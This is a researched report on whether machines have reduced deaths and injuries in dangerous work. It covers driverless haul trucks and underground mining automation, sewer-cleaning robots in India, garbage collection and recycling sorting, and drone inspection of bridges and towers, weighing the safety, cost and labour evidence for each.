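Reporting could distort the figures in either direction. Driverless trucks log their own emergency stops, while mines with drivers rely on them to report close calls, according to a sponsored Mining Magazine article that cites Komatsu. Margetts (2023), speaking at the same forum, called near misses "significantly under-reported" across the industry. If drivers report a smaller share of near misses than the trucks log, the real gap is wider than tenfold. But if a mine counts a near miss only when someone is frightened enough to report it, the figures may leave out near collisions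 between driverless trucks, and the real gap could be narrower.

The rate for mines with drivers also looks very low. At 2.76 near misses per million hours, a fleet of 50 trucks that each ran 6,000 hours a year would have less than one a year. Either Rio Tinto used a strict definition or many close calls went unrecorded.

Figures from BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia allow a better comparison, because they cover the same mine before and after it switched to driverless trucks. Between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, haul truck incidents of all kinds fell 91 percent, from 590 to 51 per million hours. Most of these incidents hurt nobody, and other changes at the mine may have contributed to the fall, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to changes in reporting alone.

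Evidence on actual injuries is thinner. Krishnan reports that Komatsu claims no injuries caused by its system since 2008, and that Caterpillar claims none from autonomous operation in more than 11 years. Such claims may leave out a mechanic who falls while servicing a truck. They are also weak evidence about deaths, because deaths are rare even with drivers. US mines employed about 38,000 truck drivers in 2018, so if all the victims were drivers, six deaths a year is roughly 16 per 100,000 drivers. At that rate, 1,000 trucks running 6,000 hours a year would have about one death every two years, and Komatsu's fleet was much smaller than that for most of the period.

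### Collisions and other incidents

Western Australia's mining regulator published summaries of 53 incidents involving driverless trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a vehicle with a driver entered a truck's reserved path, and seven of these cases ended in a collision. In another ten cases, trucks lost their grip on wet roads. A human driver can see rain or an overwatered ramp and slow down, but these trucks relied on people to set a lower speed limit.

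The best-known collision happened at Jimblebar in 2014. A controller sent a truck around a turning loop at night, into the path of a water cart. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the loop existed in the software, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground. The truck detected the cart but was going about 40 kilometers an hour, too fast to stop in time.

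In 2019, two workers had an even narrower escape while recovering trucks that had stopped after a communications failure. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes both trucks driving forward as the workers tried to board. Staff had switched off the equipment in nearby light vehicles, which removed the virtual bubbles that were holding the trucks in place. One worker was entering a cab and managed to brake, and the other stepped out of the way. Every component had worked as designed, but the workers did not realize that a stationary truck could still be in a mode that allowed it to move.

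People may also take more risks around machines they trust. One pickup driver went through an intersection less than 10 meters from a turning truck, which braked. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect the driver counted on the truck to stop, and point out that the same behavior could be fatal on a wet road.

### Who works in an automated pit

*Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (2026), a review of 45 studies, reports that mines employ 4.5 people per truck when trucks have drivers and less than 0.8 when they don't. Each truck needs several drivers because mines run day and night. The people still working in the pit operate diggers, grade and water the roads, clear spilled rock, refuel and repair the trucks, and recover them when they stop. At the Jimblebar mine, bulldozer operators who clean up around the diggers had the most incidents, because a truck's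 path could switch sides and run into their work area.

On these staffing figures alone, total harm would fall unless the remaining workers' average risk rose to more than 5.6 times its previous level (4.5 ÷ 0.8). That average would hide large differences, because a controller in a city faces almost none of the pit's risks, while a mechanic may face more than before. Mines do not usually publish separate injury rates for the two groups, and they may hire contractors for some of the maintenance.

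Controllers face other strains. One told a researcher that a single controller looks after about 25 trucks. Another researcher saw controllers work up to six hours, and sometimes a whole 12-hour shift, without a break because nobody could cover for them. An Australian trainer told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that burnout was common. High workloads make controllers quit, and the shortage then adds to the workload of those who stay.

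Mining companies generally say that they redeploy drivers. At Rio Tinto, some became controllers, some learned to operate other machines and some went to drive trucks at mines that still use drivers, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. The last group still faced the hazards of driving. The US company Freeport-McMoRan described retraining or redeploying more than 200 drivers when it converted 33 trucks at its Bagdad mine in Arizona (Krishnan). A Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees for its automated operation and accepted 80, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick do not report what happened to the others.

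### Why Australia automated first

Australia's iron ore mines had high wages, huge trucks and remote sites, where companies fly workers in for a week or more at a time. They were also big enough to spread the cost of a radio network and control room over dozens of trucks. Krishnan gives the illustration of a 40-truck mine with a deployment cost of $100 million, or $2.5 million per truck. The example below spreads this cost over ten years at 5 percent interest. It assumes that a driver costs $100,000 a year, a new truck costs $5 million and a truck with drivers runs 5,000 hours a year.

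| Yearly effect per driverless truck | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of conversion and infrastructure | −$324,000 |
| 3.7 fewer people | +$370,000 |
| 700 more operating hours, so fewer trucks to buy | +$91,000 |
| Fewer expected deaths | +$6,400 |

The 700 hours are Rio Tinto's own estimate for 2017, from a release in Mining Magazine (2018) in which the company also claimed 15 percent lower unit costs for loading and hauling. The last row uses the US death rate of 16 per 100,000 and a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $11 million. It assumes that automation removes all the risk and that the employer pays for all the harm. Even under these assumptions, safety is worth less than 2 percent of the saving on wages, so the owner of this mine would buy the system even if driving a haul truck were perfectly safe.

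The example omits fuel, maintenance and the months of disruption when a mine switches over. Krishnan puts the typical payback period at three to six years where labor is expensive. Some mines convert trucks they already own. The 78 driverless trucks at Australia's Roy Hill mine are conversions, and the companies involved say the trucks have moved more than 500 million metric tons, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

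### Why China caught up

At Chinese wages, the same system would lose money. The China National Coal Association estimates that 100 driverless trucks save about 40 million yuan ($5.6 million) a year in drivers' pay (Tech Edition, 2025). That is $56,000 per truck, about 15 percent of the saving in the Australian example. If wages were the only benefit, a Chinese mine could afford at most about $430,000 per truck on the same financing terms.

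This is partly because Chinese trucks are smaller. The 100 driverless electric trucks at the Yimin coal mine carry 90 metric tons each, according to China Daily's *Electric trucks make mining safer in China* (2025). Rio Tinto's carry about 300. A Chinese mine therefore needs more than three trucks, each with its own drivers, to match one Australian truck. Per 300 tons of capacity, the wage saving is about $187,000, roughly half the Australian figure. Chinese manufacturers also build driverless trucks in large numbers, which should lower the cost per truck.

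Government policy has also encouraged automation. LINE TODAY links the modernization of Chinese coal mines to stricter safety rules. It quotes a coal association official who said open-pit coal mines had 88 autonomous vehicles in 2020 and more than 4,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is well above GlobalData's count of trucks for July of that year, perhaps because the association used a later date or a broader definition. Mining Technology reports that China's National Energy Administration also issued a guide to technical standards for "intelligent" coal mines in 2024.

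A state-owned mine may buy driverless trucks to satisfy officials even if the trucks do not pay for themselves. But the largest owner on GlobalData's list, Guanghui Energy, is privately controlled, so commercial motives probably matter as well. High wages explain where driverless haulage began better than where it is growing now. Small mines remain difficult to automate, even in China. An Eacon vice president told Tech Edition that they tend to have more complex layouts, and that upgrading their roads and systems is expensive.

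### Loaders, explosives and coal faces underground

Underground miners face dangers including falling rock, gas, diesel fumes, dust and vehicles. Taking miners out of the tunnels can protect them from all of these at once, but automating the work is difficult because the tunnels are narrow, the ground is unpredictable and satellite signals don't reach underground.

Mines have most often succeeded in automating loaders, the low machines that scoop up blasted rock and carry it to a dumping point. More than 50 mines have installed semi-automated loaders since 2006. An operator fills the bucket by remote control, and the loader then drives itself to the dumping point and back. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries, probably in part because mines keep people and other vehicles out of the area where the loaders work. There have been lapses, such as a machine being started in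 a closed area while people were at another rock face there.

At the Northparkes mine in Australia, one operator could control four loaders but found it too tiring, so three worked best. Another mine gave up on automated loaders because they could not make the tight turns off a spiral ramp. Human drivers had managed the turns by scraping the walls if necessary, but the automated loaders stopped whenever they got too close.

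Automated drills have probably already saved at least one life. At one mine, a rockfall buried and destroyed a drill that was working with nobody beside it. But the drills cannot handle all types of ground, so at another mine an operator stays underground with the machine. Because machines do the routine drilling, people get less practice for the difficult ground they still have to handle.

Charging, or loading explosives into drilled holes, is less automated. Crews often do it close to freshly exposed rock that may fall. Haight and Burgess-Limerick mention a demonstration of automated charging underground, but no mine that used it routinely in 2023.

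In longwall coal mining, a machine shears coal from a face that can be hundreds of meters long, while a row of hydraulic supports holds up the roof. In 2020, a methane explosion at Australia's Grosvenor mine badly burned five workers at such a face. At the automated longwall that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, two miners had moved to a control room on the surface. Most of the crew remained underground, though in less dangerous places. The miners rotated between the control room and underground work, which spread the risk and kept their underground skills fresh. Further automation would leave fewer underground shifts for them to rotate through.

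China is trying to do this on a national scale. By the end of 2025 it had 1,066 "intelligent" coal mines with more than 65 percent of production capacity, according to National Energy Administration figures in GMT8 Press' *Good news came from the intelligent construction of coal mines* (2026). Mines with this label can still have people underground. The program cannot explain most of the fall in official Chinese coal mining deaths, from almost 7,000 in 2002 to 225 in 2020, because most of it came before the program expanded, while the government was closing thousands of small mines and tightening enforcement.

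### Coal machines and black lung

An earlier wave of mechanization in American coal mining began in the late 1940s, when companies brought in continuous miners, machines that tear coal from the seam with a rotating drum and replace much of the drilling, blasting and loading. The table uses historical counts from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration.

| Year | US coal miners | Deaths from accidents | Deaths per 100,000 miners |
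|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 483,000 | 643 | 133 |
| 1970 | 144,000 | 260 | 180 |
| 2000 | 108,000 | 38 | 35 |

Between 1950 and 1970, deaths fell by 60 percent, but the number of miners fell by 70 percent, so each remaining miner's yearly risk of death rose. Some of the increase may reflect longer hours, since many miners in 1950 worked only part of the week. The large drop in each miner's risk came after 1970. Congress had passed a much stricter safety law in 1969, after an explosion killed 78 men at Farmington, West Virginia.

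The same law limited coal dust, which causes black lung, an incurable scarring of the lungs. Continuous mining machines cut faster than people with hand tools and throw more fine dust into the air, but under the dust limits the disease declined for about three decades. Among miners with at least 25 years of work who took part in government screening, the share with black lung fell from about a third in the early 1970s to about 5 percent in the late 1990s.

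The share of miners with the disease then rose again. David Blackley and colleagues at NIOSH reported in 2018 that more than 10 percent of these long-serving miners had it, and about one in five in central Appalachia. Screening is voluntary, so the true share could be higher or lower. One likely cause is that companies had used up many of the thick seams and turned to thin ones, which powerful machines let them mine profitably by cutting through the surrounding rock. That rock often contains silica, whose dust harms the lungs more than coal dust does. Longer shifts and poor dust control probably also contributed.

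Deaths from accidents kept falling while the disease returned, so the fatal injury rate did not reflect this harm. Remote control can move people away from the dust, but faster cutting can make the air worse for those who stay near the face.

### Miners without machines

In 2020 the World Bank estimated that about 45 million people worked in artisanal and small-scale mining, which uses little machinery and is often informal. Industrial mines employed about 7 million, according to an estimate from the 2010s. Small-scale miners dig for gold, gems, cobalt and other minerals, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and many mine seasonally alongside farming.

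Nobody has a reliable count of how many people die when pits collapse, shafts flood or gas builds up in tunnels, because this often happens far from any official who would record a death. In February 2025, a collapse near Kéniéba in western Mali killed 48 people, most of them women. A union leader told Reuters that they had climbed into pits left by industrial miners to look for scraps of gold.

The simplest reason these miners do not use robots is that they earn so little. Someone who makes $5 a day for 300 days earns $1,500 a year, so a machine that replaced ten people would have to cost less than about $15,000 a year to save money. Many also have no legal right to the land. Banks will not lend to them, and they could lose both the site and the equipment if the police or a mining company evicted them. The veins they follow may be narrow and irregular, and few sites have the roads, power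 or network that an automated fleet needs. Many work for a share of what they find, so a machine that took over the digging could leave them with no income.

Cheaper machines, including pumps, jackhammers, excavators and mills, do reach small-scale miners. A pump can keep a shaft from flooding, but it also lets miners dig deeper in unsupported ground. In 2010, villagers in Nigeria's Zamfara state were using small mills to grind gold ore that was rich in lead. The dust spread through their homes and killed at least 400 children. Grinding the ore wet and moving the mills away from houses would have reduced the exposure at far less cost than a robot.

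## Have machines replaced people in sewers and waste collection?

Small-scale miners cannot afford machines, but India's cities can buy them with public money, and the law requires cities to use them in sewers. Yet people still climb in to do the work. *31 Sewer And Septic Tank Cleaning Deaths Reported In 2026* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the National Commission for Safai Karamcharis, a government body for sanitation workers, counted 51 deaths in sewers and septic tanks in 2025 and 31 more in 2026 by October 20. Indian cities already have several hundred sewer robots, so technical limits only partly explain why workers still go in.

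### What kills people in a sewer

Sewage that sits without air gives off hydrogen sulfide and methane. Hydrogen sulfide smells of rotten eggs, but at about 100 parts per million it deadens the sense of smell, and at several hundred it can make a person unconscious within a few breaths. Shoveling sludge releases gas trapped inside it, so a tank can become deadly after work has started. A cloth mask does not stop the gas or supply oxygen. WGBH (2019) reported that workers also drown, or fall when a rope snaps.

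When a worker collapses in a septic tank, those who go in to help often collapse too. In June 2026 three men drained a septic tank at a Delhi printing business, and the contractor then pressed them to remove the sludge by hand. The first man collapsed, the second went in to save him, and the third went in after both. All three died, according to testimony in *55 dead in five months* (Bhoomi, 2026). Two men died the same way at a house in Tamil Nadu in September (The Pioneer, *2 sanitation workers die cleaning septic tank in Tamil Nadu*, 2026). On November 24 three laborers, all about 25 years old, died in the septic tank of a Hyderabad apartment building (Pasham, *Contractors Send Workers Into Toxic Septic Tanks Despite Knowing Risks*, 2026).

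A gas detector would have warned these workers, and a harness attached to a winch lets colleagues pull someone out without going in. In 2018 a campaigner said a full set of safety gear cost no more than 5,000 rupees (about $56, at 90 rupees to the dollar), according to ThePrint's *These technologies can end manual scavenging and save lives of sewage workers*. That looks too low for proper breathing apparatus. Even at ten times that price, a city could equip more than 60 people for the cost of one robot.

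### What the law bans

India outlawed "manual scavenging," the removal of human excrement by hand, in 1993. A broader law in 2013 also banned "hazardous" cleaning, which, according to the British Safety Council, means entering a sewer or septic tank to remove waste by hand without protective gear and other cleaning devices. The law requires local authorities to use suitable machines, but it does not ban all entry, so a contractor can claim that a worker had the right equipment. In 2014 the Supreme Court ordered the government to enforce the law fully, and in 2023 it raised the compensation for a death from 1 million to 3 million rupees (about $33,000).

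Indian law defines manual scavenging and hazardous cleaning separately, so officials can report hundreds of deaths in sewers and none from manual scavenging. A minister did so in August 2026, according to Outlook India's *India's Sewer Death Crisis* (2026). By July 2024, 732 of India's 766 districts had declared themselves free of manual scavenging, but people may still be entering sewers in those districts.

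### Caste and contractors

Most of the people who do this work are Dalits, members of castes that other Hindus long treated as "untouchable." Popular Science's *182,000 Indians clean sewers largely by hand. These robots could help* quotes Milind Ranade, a labor organizer in Mumbai, who says that when some Dalits opened grocery shops in villages, nobody would buy from them. He also says that people from other castes would rather be unemployed than clean sewers. The theory that dangerous jobs pay more depends on workers being able to leave, but caste shuts Dalits out of many other jobs.

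Subcontracting passes the work down to low-paid laborers. Arun George, a co-founder of the sewer robot company Genrobotics, told ThePrint about a municipality in Kerala that might pay a contractor 1,500 rupees per manhole. The contractor would pay a laborer 500 rupees to clean three or four in a day. If the job takes a crew of three, the municipality pays about 5,250 rupees a day, and the laborers share 1,500. George's company sells robots to do this work, so his example may not be typical.

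The contractor is also an intermediary between the worker and whoever wanted the tank cleaned. After the deaths in Tamil Nadu, the Dalit Adivasi Shakti Adhikar Manch (DASAM), a campaign group, asked investigators to find out who had hired the two men and who was supervising them.

### Why the death counts disagree

| Source of the count | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's reply to parliament, 2024 | Since 2014 | 453 |
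| Minister's reply to parliament, August 2026 | January 2019 to June 2026 | 498 |
| Sanitation workers' commission, October 2026 | 2016 to October 2026 | 773 |
| Safai Karmachari Andolan, a sanitation workers' movement | Since January 2021 | 593 |
| DASAM | February to June 2026 | 55 |

ThePrint reported the figure of 453, and news articles still repeat it, but it cannot be complete because subtracting the last three years from the commission's total leaves 637 deaths for 2016 to 2023 alone. The 2024 reply may have included only cases officials had confirmed by then. A reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, used a similar definition when it gave 294 "reported and confirmed" deaths in five years.

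The minister's yearly figures add up to 381 deaths for 2019 to 2023. The commission ranks 2019, 2017 and 2022 as the three worst years, with 88 deaths in 2022, so 2018 had at most 88. The official total for 2018 to 2023 is therefore at most 469. Some accounts give more than 500, a figure that probably comes from campaigners or from a wider definition of the work.

Campaigners count many more deaths than officials do. The Wire reports that the movement has counted 593 deaths since January 2021, compared with 332 in the government's figures. DASAM also counts deaths in open drains and sewage treatment plants, which explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. DASAM recorded nine deaths in Delhi in June 2026 alone, while the commission had recorded only six there for the whole year by October. The commission relies on police, state governments, news reports and campaigners, revises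 its figures as cases come in, and has no legal duty to register every death.

### From rods to robots

Cities have been able to clear sewers from above ground for decades. In rodding, a machine spins a long metal rod through the pipe to break up a blockage. In jetting, a hose sprays water at high pressure to wash debris toward a manhole, where a suction truck can pull it out through a wide pipe. These machines work poorly on stones, building rubble and hardened silt, and their operators can't see inside the sewer. An engineer in Chhatrapati Sambhajinagar said that his city's older machines, which had no cameras, were "shooting in the dark."

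ThePrint's *Kerala start-up is putting an end to manual scavenging* describes Bandicoot, a robot that Genrobotics built to remove solid waste from the bottom of manholes. Operators wheel a frame over the opening and lower a unit with four legs, which brace it against the walls. An arm scrapes waste from the floor and corners into a bucket, which the machine lifts out. Cameras and gas sensors send data to a screen at street level, where a person steers the arm with a joystick. The company says the robot also has an automatic mode, but most of the safety comes from remote control, which keeps the operator in the open air.

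The Bandicoot sewer robot cost 1.8 to 3 million rupees in 2018. Sewer robots now sell for 3 to 3.4 million rupees (about $33,000 to $38,000), according to The Hitavada's *Manhole to Machine Mah to procure 100 robots for scavenging work* (2026). Older technology can cost more. Delhi's government paid 4 million rupees each for 200 sewer-cleaning machines in 2019, according to IIT Madras, though smaller jetting machines should cost less.

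Genrobotics had 25 robots in use in 2019 and nearly 300 by early 2025. Analytics Insight's *Genrobotics Clinches ₹17 Crore Landmark Deal to Automate Ahmedabad’s Sewer Networks* (2026), a company announcement, says that more than 180 local governments now use them, but doesn't give an updated number of robots. The state of Maharashtra plans to buy another 100 sewer robots, with vehicles, for 450 million rupees.

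### How many manholes a day?

NITI Aayog's *The AI-Powered Robot Can Clean 12 Manholes in 8 Hours*, a page from the Indian government's policy institute, gives the speed in its title. Genrobotics' *Bandicoot Robot Deployment at Rajasthan* claims 20 to 25 a day. Totals from three places allow a rough check, assuming 300 working days a year:

| Place | Robots | Manholes cleaned | Per robot per working day |
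|---|---|---|---|
| Nagpur | 3 | 8,578 in 11 months | About 10 |
| Chennai | 3 | Over 5,000 in a year, including storm drains | About 6 |
| Rajasthan | 32 | 50,494 since 2022 | About 5, if each robot worked for only one year |

The Nagpur figures come from Nagpur Today's *CEO Nagpur Smart City emphasis on Robotic Scavenging to protect heath workers* (2023), and the Chennai figures from Industrial Automation India (2025) and Genrobotics' *Robotic Manhole Cleaning in Chennai*. Many of Rajasthan's robots have presumably been there for more than a year, and if so, they cleaned fewer than five manholes a day. Nagpur's robots cleaned close to 12 a day but removed only 313 cubic meters of silt, or about 36 liters (three or four buckets) per manhole. Much of the work may therefore have been light.

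### What a clean manhole costs

The example below compares a basic robot with the vehicle-mounted version that Ahmedabad ordered. The basic robot costs 3.2 million rupees, which the buyer pays off over ten years at 10 percent interest. The example also assumes 1 million rupees a year for two operators, upkeep and transport, a figure invented for illustration. Ahmedabad's 170-million-rupee contract covers seven robots with five years of operation and maintenance, or about 4.9 million rupees per robot per year. That figure assumes the robots are worthless after five years, although the company says a robot can last ten.

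| Manholes per robot per day | Basic robot, rupees per manhole | Ahmedabad contract, rupees per manhole |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,010 | 3,240 |
| 12 | 420 | 1,350 |
| 20 | 250 | 810 |

George's figure of 1,500 rupees per manhole dates from 2018. With inflation of roughly 40 percent, a city would now pay a contractor about 2,100 rupees. On these assumptions, the basic robot saves the city money even at five manholes a day and would pay for itself in about 18 months. Genrobotics' account in Orato (2023) gives the same payback period. For the vehicle-mounted version, the company claims 28 months "under optimum conditions." Ahmedabad's robots would have to clean about eight manholes a day to match the contractor's price.

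A contractor deciding whether to buy a robot weighs its cost only against the crew's wages. In 2018, three laborers earning 500 rupees a day each, and cleaning three or four manholes a day between them, cost about 430 rupees per manhole. The figure is perhaps 600 now. The basic robot beats that only if it cleans more than eight manholes a day, and the vehicle-mounted one would have to clean 27. So a robot that is a good buy for the city can still lose the contractor money. If a city pays by the manhole and lets the contractor choose the method, the contractor will probably use laborers with buckets.

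The comparison covers only work in the manhole. Rajasthan uses jetting and suction trucks alongside its robots for the rest. But a robot can also save costs that aren't included in the price of a crew. The engineer in Chhatrapati Sambhajinagar estimated that his city saved 20 to 30 million rupees a year, mostly because it no longer had to dig up blocked sewers.

### Have deaths fallen where cities bought robots?

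The minister's figures show 132 deaths in 2019 and 47 in 2025, a fall of nearly two-thirds. The commission has since raised the 2025 figure to 51. Robots are very unlikely to have caused most of the fall. The largest drop came in 2020, to 34 deaths, when few cities had a robot and the pandemic was disrupting both the work and the reporting of deaths. Deaths then rose to 88 in 2022, while cities were buying more robots, and have fallen every year since. Only about 180 of the more than 4,000 Indian towns with a local government have robots.

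A proper test would compare the change in deaths after a city bought robots with the change over the same period in similar cities that did not. Nobody seems to have published one. It would need many cities, because deaths in any single city are rare. A city that averages one death every two years has about a 22 percent chance of going three years without any, even if the risk stays the same. Cities may also buy robots because workers have just died there, and deaths would then tend to fall even if the robots had no effect.

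The NITI Aayog page repeats a company figure that manual entry into sewers fell by 90 percent in participating cities. Fewer entries should mean fewer deaths, but the page does not explain how anyone counted the entries, and contractors who send people in illegally are unlikely to keep a record.

The commission still recorded seven deaths in Delhi in 2025 and six in the first ten months of 2026, seven years after the city brought in its 200 machines. There might have been more deaths without the machines, but they clearly did not end the practice.

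### Narrow lanes, private tanks and idle robots

Pune received three Bandicoot robots in May 2022, partly to clean manholes in slums and narrow streets. Bhagat (2025), in *Pune's Robotic Manhole Cleaners Lie Unused While Manual Scavenging Continues*, found two of them in a public garden, where they had stood for months. A city official said the machines did not fit in streets less than 6 feet (1.8 meters) wide, and that workers cleaned the manholes in slums by hand. An engineer said all three machines worked, but were idle because a late tender had left the city without a company to run them.

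Narrow lanes may be becoming less of a problem. In Ahmedabad's version, the robotic unit detaches from its truck and, according to the company, can pass through a lane 80 centimeters wide. Around Panchkula, in northern India, a local engineer used robots in village lanes that suction and jetting trucks struggled to enter, and expected to finish one village's sewers in ten days instead of months. Ahmedabad's contract also addresses Pune's other problem by paying for five years of operation as well as the machines.

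None of this helps much with private septic tanks, where the deaths in Hyderabad, Tamil Nadu and the Delhi printing business all occurred. A homeowner or building manager needs a tank emptied once every few years and calls whoever is cheap and available. Suction trucks can remove the liquid, but thick sludge stays at the bottom, and the men in Delhi went in to remove it. A robot called Homosep Atom, which cuts up the sludge with blades and then sucks it out, has reached 16 cities, according to the Department of Science and Technology's *India's 1st septic tank cleaning robot strengthening Swatch Bharat campaign*. A city could run such robots as a public service and subsidize the price so that owners have no reason to call an illegal contractor.

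Enforcement also remains weak. An organizer for the Safai Karmachari Andolan told Popular Science in 2019 that nobody had been held to account under the 1993 law in 26 years. By October 2026, families had received full compensation for only 9 of the 31 deaths recorded that year. Rashid Karimbanakkal, another of the robot company's founders, says that the higher compensation ordered in 2023 pushed cities to buy machines. That is plausible, but cities have less reason to buy them if they expect to pay compensation late or not at all.

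### What became of the cleaners?

Genrobotics and NITI Aayog say that more than 3,000 sanitation workers have learned to operate the robots. Roughly 300 robots are in the field, so there are about ten trained workers for each, far more than one machine needs. Unless they take turns, many of them must be doing something else. According to NITI Aayog's page, a 2023 survey by the Tata Institute of Social Sciences found better income stability and social standing among more than 70 percent of former cleaners who had trained as operators. The page gives neither the survey's title nor its sample size, so the figure is weak evidence.

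Independent evidence is mostly anecdotal. In the villages around Panchkula, the robot took over the digging, but manual scavengers still carried the waste away and disposed of it. They no longer risked suffocating underground, but they still faced infection and stigma. Delhi made experienced sewer cleaners owners of its machines, to run as small businesses, but there seems to be no study of how much they earned afterward.

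Losing the work is a danger for people with few other choices. Vijay Dalvi, an activist in Mumbai, told Popular Science that he supported the machines but that they must not put existing workers out of a job. The 2013 law promises former manual scavengers cash, training and cheap loans for a new occupation. A cleaner who gets none of these and loses his job to a robot may look for work with a contractor who empties septic tanks.

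### Side-loading garbage trucks

American refuse collectors do legal and mostly registered work, but their fatal injury rate of 37.4 in 2024 was still about eleven times the national average. By one estimate, their overall injury rate is 3.6 times the average. On a traditional truck, one or two helpers ride on a step at the back and jump down at each house to lift or roll containers to the hopper. Passing cars hit them, they fall from the step, and the lifting wears out their backs and shoulders. Broken glass and needles can cut them through the bag.

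An automated side-loading truck needs only a driver. The driver uses a joystick in the cab to extend an arm, which grips a standard wheeled cart, tips it into the truck and puts it back. Scottsdale, Arizona, helped develop the first of these trucks in the late 1960s, so the technology is much older than modern AI. Newer versions add cameras that help find the cart and guide the arm.

Replacing three collectors with one driver could greatly reduce deaths. At the 2024 rate, 100,000 three-person crews would have 112 expected deaths. If one driver replaced each crew and faced the average truck driver's risk of 25.7 deaths per 100,000 workers, expected deaths would fall by 77 percent, and the remaining worker would be safer too. The actual reduction could be larger or smaller, because garbage trucks travel more slowly than freight trucks but stop hundreds of times a day among parked cars and pedestrians.

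Drivers still have to get out when a cart has fallen over or waste jams in the hopper, and they now do it alone, with nobody to watch the traffic or call for help. Sitting and twisting toward the arm all day can also hurt the neck and back. But they do almost no heavy lifting, which helps older workers stay in the job.

The arm needs room and a cart in the right place. It can't work in alleys, past rows of parked cars, under overhead wires or at apartment blocks, and it can't pick up discarded sofas. Cities therefore tend to keep manual crews for their densest streets and heaviest objects. Those crews may have a higher injury rate than before, even as the total number of injuries falls. With a simple lift on the back of the truck, workers could roll a cart onto it instead of raising the load themselves, but they would still be standing in traffic.

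### Sorting robots and waste pickers

Workers at recycling plants stand beside a conveyor belt and pull out items that don't belong or are worth selling. The belt also carries needles, glass, dust and, increasingly, lithium batteries that can catch fire. Sorting robots use a camera to photograph the stream, software to identify each object, and an arm with a suction cup to pick it up. Manufacturers claim up to about 80 picks a minute, roughly twice a person's pace. Sorting suits robots because the belt is indoors, the objects are light, and missing a bottle harms nobody.

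Sorting robots take over the steady picking, but people still check the output, replace worn suction cups and clear jams. Clearing a jam can be the most dangerous task in the plant, because a conveyor or baling press that starts unexpectedly can crush the person inside. This work falls to maintenance staff and temporary workers, who need time and authority to shut the machine off first.

Most of the world's waste sorters work outside sorting plants. An estimated 15 to 20 million people make a living by collecting and selling recyclable material, often from streets and open dumps. Burning waste, trucks and unstable slopes can kill them. In March 2017 part of the Koshe dump in Addis Ababa collapsed and killed more than 100 people, including waste pickers and families who lived beside it.

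Machines can remove waste pickers from these hazards by taking away their income. In the early 2000s Cairo hired European companies to collect household waste with compactor trucks. This cut off many of the Zabbaleen, the city's traditional collectors, from the material they sorted and sold. These sealed trucks crush everything together, so little is worth recovering at the dump.

Pune, whose sewer robots sat in a garden, has worked since 2008 with SWaCH, a cooperative of waste pickers, to collect household waste. Its members go from door to door, charge households a small fee and keep the right to sell what they sort. They still push heavy carts and handle mixed waste, but they collect it before it reaches a dump, and residents can make the work safer by wrapping broken glass and keeping wet waste separate.

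## Do robots and drones spare inspectors dangerous work?

Inspection is much easier for a robot than sewer work, because it mostly involves looking and measuring rather than digging and lifting. A drone can photograph a bolt without touching it and retake the picture if it is blurred. Using a machine also costs less, because sending a person often means paying for scaffolding, ropes, a lane closure or a plant shutdown on top of wages. An employer can avoid those extra costs even if the same inspector stays on the payroll to study the pictures.

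Drones and crawling robots collect images and measurements, which takes people off ladders and out of tanks. AI can then search the images for cracks, but people already did that job safely at a desk. Someone usually still has to go onto the structure to repair the cracks.

### A bridge with and without a drone

To see the underside of a bridge, inspectors often ride in a bucket on the arm of a special truck. Using the truck means closing a lane and putting the crew beside moving traffic. The New York State Thruway Authority's *SMART Grant Stage 1 Final Implementation Report* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison near Buffalo in which a drone team and a conventional crew covered a bridge and several overhead signs in one shift. The authority reports that efficiency rose 40 percent, lane closures were shorter, and inspectors did much of their work farther from the road.

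For one bridge, the drone cut the cost of inspection from $11,200 to $4,200, according to U.S. DOT's *Combining Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) with Advanced Digital Workflows* (2026), a summary by the federal transportation department. Older results from other states, several of them in U.S. DOT's *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) for Roadway Operations*, vary widely:

| State agency | What it inspected | Saving with a drone |
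|---|---|---|
| New York | One bridge | $7,000 (63 percent) |
| Michigan | The deck of a four-lane bridge | $4,350 (95 percent) |
| Oregon | Bridges suitable for drones | $10,200 per project |
| Minnesota | 39 bridges of many types | $540 to $21,000 (40 percent on average) |

Most of the saving is in the cost of reaching the bridge. U.S. DOT divides Oregon's $10,200 saving into $3,900 for staff time, $2,800 for equipment rental and $3,500 for traffic control. Total staff time fell by only 10 percent, because planning flights and processing images added 30 percent to office hours. The safety gain is larger than that 10 percent suggests, because desk work replaced some of the time spent beside traffic. In another set of cases, U.S. DOT put the daily rent at $3,000 for an under-bridge truck and $300 for an inspection drone.

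New York's projections for the whole state are much weaker evidence. The Thruway Authority expects drones to save more than $219 million a year and cut hazardous work hours by 60 percent. Only about $32 million of the savings is lower operating cost, and much of the rest depends on the value of shorter traffic delays. The authority also projects that its own inspection costs will fall by 85 percent, more than the 63 percent at the test bridge.

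Federal rules also limit the use of drones. They specify how inspectors must examine each part of a bridge, so for now drones can supplement the required inspections but not replace them. U.S. DOT describes experiments in which a drone could not see every inspection point, so the researchers assumed that a truck would still be needed, but for less time. The National Academies' *Automated Applications for Infrastructure Owner-Operator Fleets* (2024) describes a Florida test which found that small drones could detect cracks as fine as 0.02 inches (0.5 millimeters). But an ordinary camera drone cannot scrape off rust or tap concrete to hear whether it is hollow.

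### Towers, tanks and boilers

Drones also spare workers some dangerous inspections on cell towers and power lines. A technician who only needs to know whether an antenna bracket has rusted can stay on the ground. Power companies use drones with heat-sensing cameras to find failing connections, which can replace some low helicopter flights along the line. But camera drones don't install antennas or replace insulators, so climbers and line workers still do that work.

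Preparing a tank or boiler for inspection can take longer than inspecting it. Before anyone goes in, workers have to empty the vessel, isolate it from pipes and machinery, ventilate it and test the air. They may then build scaffolding to reach the upper walls. A drone in a protective cage can photograph those walls without scaffolding. A crawler with magnetic wheels can climb steel and measure its thickness with ultrasound, but the probe needs good contact, so someone may have to clean the surface first.

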